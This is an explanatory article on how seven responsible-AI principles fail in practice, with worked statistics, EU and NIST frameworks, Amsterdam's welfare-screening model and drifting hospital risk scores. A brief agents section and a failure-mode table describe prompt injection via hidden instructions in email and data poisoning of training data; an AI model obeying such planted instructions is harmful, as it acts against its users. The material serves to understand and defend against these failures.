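# How the seven pillars of responsible AI fail in practice, and how each failure is controlled

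## What the seven pillars are and how a principle becomes a failure that can be tested

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence so that it does its job without wronging the people it affects. Governments, companies and standards bodies usually describe it as a list of properties an AI system should have, called principles or pillars. Seven of them recur: fairness, reliability, privacy, security, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Most people would agree with all seven, but a hospital or a city also needs to know what a breach of fairness would look like in its own data, who would notice it first, and what that person could do about it.

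### Where the lists come from

Two of the best-known lists of principles for responsible AI have seven items each, and the lists partly overlap. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drafted by an independent expert group that the Commission set up in 2018, gives seven requirements. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

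| Pillar | EU expert group, 2019 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Security | Part of technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Transparency | Transparency | Half of "accountable and transparent", plus explainable and interpretable |
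| Accountability | Accountability | Half of "accountable and transparent" |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | No item; human intervention comes up under safety |
| (no pillar) | Societal and environmental well-being | Safe |

NIST split the European group's single heading for accuracy, safety and resistance to attack into three. It also combined accountability with transparency, reasoning that nobody can answer for a system whose workings are hidden, and treated explanation separately. In NIST's scheme, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the result means for the person using it.

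Neither safety nor well-being has its own pillar. Leaving out safety matters little, because an AI system usually endangers someone through an unreliable output, a successful attack or an inattentive supervisor, and the pillars already cover each of those. The lack of a pillar for societal and environmental well-being is a bigger problem, because a system could pass on all seven and still add to harms involving energy use, jobs or democracy. These harms come from many systems combined and are hard to trace to one failure in one system.

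There is no single official list of pillars. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has a framework for bank examiners with six pillars, divided into sixteen components. NIST's list, in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), may not last. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general.

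### What a prediction is and the four ways it can turn out

Much of the evidence about failing AI systems rests on a few simple ratios. For example, a lender may want to know which of its 100 borrowers will fall behind on their repayments. Its records of past borrowers include whether each one fell behind, and this recorded outcome is called the label. A computer fits a mathematical rule, called a model, to those records. The model turns facts about a new borrower, such as income, existing debts and years in the job, into a score, say from 0 to 1. The lender then picks a threshold, say 0.6, and the model flags everyone who scores above it.

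A label is what somebody recorded, which may not match what happened. If the lender's staff recorded late payments for some customers and ignored them for others, the model learns the staff's habits as well as the borrowers' behaviour.

A year later the lender can compare the flags with what happened:

| | Model flagged | Model did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell behind | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
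| Kept up | 18 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 8 of 26, or 31%. More than two in three flagged customers would therefore have paid on time.

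Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here. This model classifies 80 of every 100 people correctly, fewer than the 90 that a model that never flagged anyone would get right.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the lender lowers it, the model might catch 9 of the 10 defaults but wrongly flag 36 of the other 90 customers, and PPV would fall to 20%. The right threshold depends on whether missing a default or wrongly suspecting a customer does more harm, and on who bears that harm.

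PPV also depends on how common the condition is. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of people who have the condition. Then

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1, this gives the 31% above. If only 1 borrower in 100 falls behind, the same model's PPV drops to about 4%, even though its sensitivity and false positive rate are unchanged. Fraud and many medical emergencies are rare, so a model with a respectable sensitivity and false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms.

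Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't need a threshold. Pairing each of the 10 borrowers who fell behind with each of the 90 who kept up makes 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the borrower who fell behind had the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Developers like to quote the AUROC because it sums up a model in one number, but it doesn't show a deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, how many false alarms its staff will face.

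### From a principle to a named owner

The lender can use these measures to test a principle. To test a promise to treat borrowers fairly whatever their ethnic origin, for example, it first needs a property it can measure. The false positive rate is a reasonable candidate, since a false positive here is a reliable customer whom the lender treats as a bad risk. Suppose the 100 borrowers form two ethnic groups of 50, each with 5 people who fell behind and 45 who kept up. If 5 of the 18 false positives are in the first group and 13 are in the second, the rates are 11% and 29%, a difference that the overall rate of 20% does not show.

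The lender might now limit the gap to 5 percentage points. Both the limit and the measure are choices that NIST leaves to human judgement. NIST also warns that reducing a system's harmful biases does not necessarily make it fair. A model with equal false positive rates could still shut out customers who can't use an online form.

The next step is to identify the failure mode, the specific way the property breaks. The model might give weight to postcode, which in this town is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for ethnicity. The lender then needs a warning signal. It can recalculate the gap every quarter, but this signal arrives late because the lender has to wait months to learn who kept up their repayments. The share of each group that the model flags is a cruder signal, but it is available the same day.

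A control is anything that prevents, detects or limits the failure. The lender could drop the postcode and test the model on old cases before launch, send every flagged case to a member of staff, or switch the model off. Each control needs an owner, one person named by job title who receives the signal, such as the quarterly figure, and has the authority to act on it.

Published frameworks cover this chain unevenly. In July 2020 the European High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It asks whether an organisation has defined risk metrics and risk levels, whether the people overseeing a system have been specifically trained to do so, and whether there is a "stop button". These questions are good and far more concrete than the principles behind them, but an organisation picks its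 own metrics and grades its own answers, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system that does well complies with the requirements. NIST instead divides the work into four functions. "Map" sets out the context and the risks, "measure" tracks the risks, "manage" acts on them, and "govern", which runs through the other three, is where owners should be assigned.

### Language models and agents

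A language model fits the table of four outcomes less neatly, because most requests have many acceptable answers. Testers usually give the model a fixed set of tasks and grade the results. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it, then train it further to follow instructions. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, one fragment at a time. An agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open an email, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. This loop repeats until the task is finished. The design creates a security risk, because an email from a stranger enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model may follow either. Errors can also do more harm, because the software may have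 sent a message or deleted a file before anyone reads the output. The simple ratios still apply to defences such as a filter that screens incoming email for malicious text, which is a yes/no model with a sensitivity and a false positive rate like the lender's.

### Whether principles change anything

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against lists like these in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, which had come to resemble those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance misleading because principles work in medicine thanks to four things that AI development lacked: a common aim and duties to patients, an old profession with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and accountability to courts and licensing bodies. People could therefore agree on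 the word "fairness" while disagreeing deeply about what it requires, and a company could sign up to it without changing anything.

The usual reply is that the law has since caught up. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers, the organisations that build AI systems, and on deployers. The heaviest fall on "high-risk" systems, among which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Five articles match the pillars closely:

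| Article | What a high-risk system must have | Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training and test data that suit the purpose and represent the people concerned, with checks for bias | Fairness |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events throughout its life | Accountability |
| 13 | Instructions that let a deployer interpret the output and use it properly | Transparency |
| 14 | A design that people can effectively oversee while it runs | Human oversight |
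| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliability, security |

Privacy is missing from the table mainly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has covered it since 2018.

None of these five articles applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public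 authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 50 imposes a narrower transparency duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark synthetic text, images and sound as such. The European Parliament and Council gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

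The Omnibus also changed some of the content. It weakened oversight by softening the duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with into a duty to support their learning. But it also removed an obstacle to the lender's fairness test. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing each person's ethnicity, and EU privacy law largely forbids organisations to process that information. The AI Act had made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends it to deployers, and to AI systems outside the high-risk class, where the processing is strictly necessary.

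The AI Act goes a good way towards answering Mittelstadt on legal accountability, at least on paper. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order access, inspect premises and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, which are powers that no list of principles provided. The gap in proven methods remains. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure, and the technical standards that should help providers meet such requirements are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The lender would find no rule on how large a gap in false positive rates is too large.

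Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but a critic who thinks it demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay. Until December 2027, older and more general laws on data protection, equal treatment and decisions by public bodies bind most high-risk systems in Europe.

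### The failure modes and their cases

Each pillar can break in many ways. These nine are specific enough to test for.

| Pillar | Failure mode | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A model wrongly flags one group more often than another | Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications |
| Reliability | A fixed model loses accuracy as patients, data or practice change | Hospital risk scores that lose accuracy unnoticed |
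| Reliability | Changes to the product around a model make its output worse | A coding assistant that got worse after three product changes |
| Privacy | A model stores passages of its training text and reproduces them (memorisation) | Language models that repeat their training data |
| Security | A model follows instructions hidden in material it reads (prompt injection) | Hidden instructions in an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot |
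| Security | An attacker plants material in the training data (data poisoning) | Poisoned documents in training data |
| Transparency | A person can't find out why a system decided against them | A refused phone contract in Vienna |
| Accountability | Nobody with the power to stop a system answers for its errors | Australia's automated welfare debts |
| Human oversight | Reviewers accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking (automation bias) | Doctors' review of insurance claims at Cigna |

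## Bias: Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications

In 2019 Amsterdam began to build Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. At the time, caseworkers referred applications they found suspicious. An investigation can be hard on the applicant. Officials may ask for bank statements, call the person in for a meeting or visit their home unannounced, and payments may come late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

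Outsiders can rarely check how a project like this went, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations exist of public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam was unusually open, and handed over its code and documents at once when the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for them in January 2023. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier case of this. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

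### Fifteen features and 3,400 old cases

The city tried to prevent discrimination by withholding gender, nationality and age from the model, along with postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Smart Check used 15 features, or facts about an application, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team chose a model called an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

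A model can disadvantage a group even when its data doesn't record who belongs to that group. This is called proxy discrimination, and it can happen in two ways.

One way bias can enter the model is through features that correlate with the protected trait. The number of addresses is a plausible example. If recent migrants have moved house more often than people who grew up in the city, a model that adds points for extra addresses will add them more often for migrants. Dropping that feature helps only if the other 14 don't together carry the same information, and several weak proxies combined can identify a group quite well. Proxies are also at issue in Mobley v. Workday, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants.

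Bias can also enter through the labels. The city trained Smart Check on the outcomes of about 3,400 past investigations, so if investigators tended to wrongly find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn to do the same. Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, which the city consulted, pointed to this risk. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

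The classic example of label bias comes from US health care. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial model that selected patients with complex needs to receive extra help. The model predicted what each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They made up 17.7% of those who got the extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised that to 46.5%.

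An ordinary accuracy test would miss this problem because it compares the model's predictions with the same kind of cost data the model learned from. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Amsterdam had no such independent measure. The training labels came from investigators' judgements, and in the later tests investigators also decided which of the model's flags were wrong.

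### Why the first test had several answers

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

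Lighthouse Reports published several measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows of this table can be worked out from the others.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
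| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate: applications that did warrant investigation | about 47% | about 60% |
| Sensitivity | about 44% | about 59% |

The base rates come from dividing the second row by the third. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 is 0.53, so 53% had nothing wrong and 47% warranted investigation. The same division gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Sensitivity is the share of applicants correctly flagged (34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% for Dutch applicants) divided by the base rate.

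The size and direction of the bias depend heavily on the measure used. By the city's measure, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, it was 70% more likely to flag those who were non-Dutch. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken than flags on non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model was biased against the Dutch.

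A better model could narrow these gaps, but it could not close all of them while the base rates differ. With *p* as the base rate, *s* as sensitivity and *f* as the false positive rate, the earlier formula for PPV rearranges to

*f* = *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Suppose a better model had the same sensitivity (50%) and PPV (64%) in both groups. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rates would be about 25% and 42%. Making those rates equal too would require equal base rates or a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

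The formula rules out equality on all three measures at once, but it allows equality on two. A city could equalise the false positive rate and PPV, for instance, if it accepted catching a larger share of the errors in Dutch applications than in non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

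The city's measure divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, but a group with a higher base rate has a smaller share of people who can be wrongly flagged. At these base rates, a model could be perfectly equal on this measure and pass the city's test, but among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would still be about 31% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants, which many people would call unfair.

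Dutch officials have had a fairness handbook, a national framework for algorithms and other guides to such choices. But *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists often still don't know how far the statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

The base rates may also be unreliable. They describe the cases in the city's data as investigators judged them, and they are far too high for applicants in general, since caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people on welfare. They could also carry the label bias described above. Suppose that for 5 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model raised a flag and the investigator wrongly agreed with it. Those 5 would appear in the table as correct flags. Counting them as mistaken would raise the share of mistaken flags among non-Dutch applicants from 33% to 43%, above the Dutch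 figure of 40%, reversing one of the model's apparent biases.

### How reweighting works

The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. In the usual version of this method, each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

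In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, 600 were of people with a Western nationality and 400 were of people with a non-Western one. Investigators labelled 280 of the Western group and 240 of the non-Western group as warranting investigation, which is 52% of the total. If nationality made no difference, 52% of each group would have that label.

| | Actual cases | Cases if nationality made no difference | Weight |
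|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 280 | 312 | 1.11 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 320 | 288 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 240 | 208 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 160 | 192 | 1.20 |

During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.20 counts 1.2 times as much as a mistake on a case with a weight of 1. In the weighted data, 52% of each group is labelled as warranting investigation, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the label. The weights don't change the features or the labels.

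On the test data, reweighting gave the two nationality groups almost the same share of wrong flags, as the city wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications for scrutiny. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting substantially widened the gap in PPV between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as expected from the formula. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and people without children. Among people with nothing wrong, the first model had already been more likely to flag the parents. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

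This was always a risk, because reweighting by nationality balances the data by nationality only. Parents of different nationalities may differ in their housing, income or benefit history, so changing the weights on their cases also changes what the model learns about parents.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The pilot lasted from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, from April to August according to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

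The journalists found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and that about the same proportion of flagged applications warranted investigation. The bias also appeared to have reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

In the city's more favorable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. That account gives no figures, whereas the journalists used totals that the city had calculated for them, so their account of the model's performance is better supported. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025 and marked "out of use", still describes the model as selecting cases better than staff do and treating groups more equally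 on almost every sensitive characteristic.

More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for live use. This likely explains the excess flags, and raising the threshold would have been easy.

Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women on the older test data. Unless the reversal was due to chance, either the applications or the way investigators judged them must have changed between the two sets.

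In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city's own test had found the same pattern among its caseworkers, which is a clue to the cause. Investigators decided which of the model's flags were wrong. If they found fault more readily with men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those groups would have counted as mistakes, and the model would have seemed biased against women and Dutch applicants. This is speculation, but the published results don't rule it out.

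Chance could also plausibly explain the gap. How often chance would produce a gap this large depends on the counts for each group, which Lighthouse Reports released in a separate data file, giving only the percentage gap in its article. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. If Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged 20% of all applicants, the numbers would be 176 and 144, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in twenty. The journalists compared eight overlapping groupings, by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, so one such gap would not be very surprising.

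"Inconclusive" therefore seems an accurate description of the gap between men and women. But an inconclusive result gave the city no grounds for calling the model fair either, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council endorsed the decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

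### Whether the city should have tried

Some critics rejected the project long before the pilot produced results. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and, more broadly, to the city's use of algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. In response, the team dropped age and some other variables but continued the project.

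The argument about proportion is strong, though the 3% needs careful interpretation. Smart Check looked for incorrect applications, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and correcting a mistake early can spare someone a debt later. The city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. Still, the model screened every applicant to find a small minority, and the council spoke for the people its mistakes would harm.

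Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected on technical as well as moral grounds. He warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such effects would be hard to detect. The result for parents supported his general concern. De Zwart agreed that the city had used every tool that responsible AI recommends, but he still thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he told the city that it hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

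Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) extends the objection to risk profiling in general, which it says threatens rights including the presumption of innocence and the right to social security. Better test results would not answer that objection. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has reviewed systems for government ministries, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

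The builders' best argument is that when the city dropped the model, it went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," said Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The council's members didn't dispute the point. Anke van der Vliet, one of the longest-serving, said they had always called the existing system discriminatory.

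Stopping was reasonable given the pilot's results, because a model that finds errors no better than caseworkers offers little benefit to offset any risk of discrimination. But Berkers is right that this left the question of the caseworkers' bias unresolved. The project had measured that bias, which few public bodies have done, and the city could have acted on the results without any AI. The city promised a report on bias in the human process, then postponed it several times.

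### Controls

Checking the label should come first, because the other tests depend on it. The city could have had two investigators judge the same files separately, with names and nationalities removed, and measured how often they agreed. It could also have reviewed a random sample of all applications, because records of past investigations include only people someone already suspected. Investigating people at random would impose the kind of burden the city wanted to reduce. A review on paper with no consequences, like the one in the first test, would avoid most of that burden, but it would miss errors that only a bank statement reveals.

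Comparing error rates between groups exposed the bias in Amsterdam's first model before that model had affected anyone. But this method only detects bias against groups that someone thinks to check, and nobody thought to check parents. Some tools search the data for groups with unusual results without being told which groups to check, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied one to another Dutch system.

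Intersectional tests, which look at combinations such as migrant mothers, soon have too few people in each group. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applicants by gender, Western or non-Western nationality and parenthood gives eight groups of 200 on average. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group, the number flagged in a group would commonly vary between 12 and 28 by chance alone, so only a very large bias would stand out. A city of Amsterdam's size can therefore hardly test De Zwart's worry about still smaller groups.

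The comparison with human caseworkers was perhaps the best part of the project, but the city lost it during the pilot, when it mattered most. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person also reviewed each application, while the Algorithm Register describes a human check after an application was flagged. Such a check doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the flag. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker would have kept the comparison and helped to show whether the bias against women came from the model, the applicants or the investigators.

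A live trial also needs a stopping rule, written before it starts. Amsterdam had someone with the authority and willingness to stop its trial, which many projects lack. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination "with certainty", but no finite trial of any model or caseworker could meet that standard. A workable rule would specify the largest acceptable gap between groups, the number of applications needed to detect it, and what happens if the result is still unclear at the end.

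If the model wrongly flags about 10% of applicants, a trial needs roughly 7,200 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference, like the one between women and men, at the usual standard of evidence. The pilot had fewer than a quarter of that. De Koning had asked for another 12 months, which might have been about enough at the pilot's pace. But he wanted to refine the model during that time as well as test it, and each change would have restarted the count.

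## Reliability: hospital risk scores that lose accuracy unnoticed

Amsterdam ended its experiment after a pilot of a few months, but hospitals often use a risk score for years. The model usually stays fixed while patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. A hospital can easily miss that date because some familiar performance measures hardly change while the model's flags become less useful.

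### The veterans' risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) scores its primary care patients every week with a model called Care Assessment Needs, which estimates each patient's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. The VHA then ranks patients from 0 to 99 by estimated risk, and several of its offices treat a rank of 90 or more as high risk. They use this label, for example, to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Because the threshold is a rank, the VHA always labels about a tenth of its patients high risk, however ill they are as a group.

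Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They took each patient's last score of the year, from 2016 to 2020, and checked it against what had happened to the patient by the following March. They used the same version of the model throughout, built on 2016 records and in service from January 2019. The last three columns of this table can be calculated from their counts.

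| Scores from December | Died or went into hospital | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 89.87% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 89.85% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 89.79% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 90.00% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 89.87% | 48.0% | 14.2% |

Accuracy was the same in the first and last years, to two decimal places, because correct flags fell from 1.82% of all patients to 1.42% while correct decisions not to flag rose by the same 0.40 points. Over the same period, positive predictive value (PPV) fell by 4 points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate led to 18,288 more false positives in the last year. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed this decline, and would have seen a slight improvement in the year PPV fell most.

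The earlier formula for PPV, a form of Bayes' rule, shows where most of the fall came from. Its denominator is the share of patients flagged, so with *q* for that share, and *s* and *p* as before,

PPV = *sp* / *q*.

For 2016 this gives 0.484 × 3.76 / 9.99, or 18.2%. Replacing only the 3.76 with the 2020 figure of 2.97 gives 14.4%, very close to the actual 14.2%. So about 3.8 points of the 4-point drop follow from the outcome becoming rarer while the VHA kept flagging a tenth of its patients. If it had let the number of flags shrink and kept the original sensitivity and false positive rate, PPV would still have fallen to about 14.9%, so most of the drop came from the rarer outcome rather than from flagging a fixed tenth of patients.

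Whether this counts as decay in the model is debatable. Even a perfect model that flagged a tenth of patients would have had a PPV of only 38% in 2016 and 30% in 2020, because there were too few true cases to fill the list. The VHA's model reached about 48% of that maximum in both years. Its AUROC also stayed stable, which suggests that it ranked patients about as well as before.

But its probabilities became less accurate. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020. That was close to the actual rate of 3.8% in 2016, but about a quarter too high by 2020. Kolla and colleagues found the same problem among the patients with the highest predicted risks, for whom the prediction matters most.

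The flags also became less reliable. Among high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, 61% of those scored in 2018 were false positives, compared with 69% of those scored in 2020. The VHA's quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who received such a visit, hardly changed (2.9% and 2.8%), even though the makeup of the high-risk group did. An unneeded palliative visit probably does little harm, but a manager who assumed the list was as accurate as it had been two years earlier would have been wrong.

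Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but that explanation looks incomplete given their own yearly figures. They compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither comparison covered the largest single drop, which came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The December 2019 scores covered outcomes only until March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to disrupt American hospitals. As the researchers point out, better data or new diagnostic criteria can also change how often an outcome appears in the records. A change in how the VHA recorded hospital stays would look much the same in this table as an improvement in veterans' health.

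### Four kinds of drift

The inputs can drift, for example when patients get older or switch from clinic visits to video calls. If the inputs still relate to the outcome as before, a good model may remain accurate, though it can predict poorly for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. The frequency of the outcome can also drift, as it did among the veterans.

A third kind, often called concept drift, is a change in the relation between the two. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which a patient's past medication no longer predicts future blood pressure in the same way. Similarly, a veteran with no recent clinic visits was perhaps healthy in 2018, but in 2020 might have been ill and staying away. These kinds of drift often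 occur together, and a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which is responsible.

The fourth kind comes from acting on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would get worse if nobody did anything. Nurses respond to the flags and prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show 20 true positives and 80 false ones, a PPV of 20%, although the model was right about 40 patients. In a simulation of this effect, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*) found that when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, PPV appeared to be about 65% lower than it really was. A hospital that relied on such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

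### A sepsis model that was weak on arrival

Some models perform badly from the start. Epic, which has about 41% of the US market for hospital record systems, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

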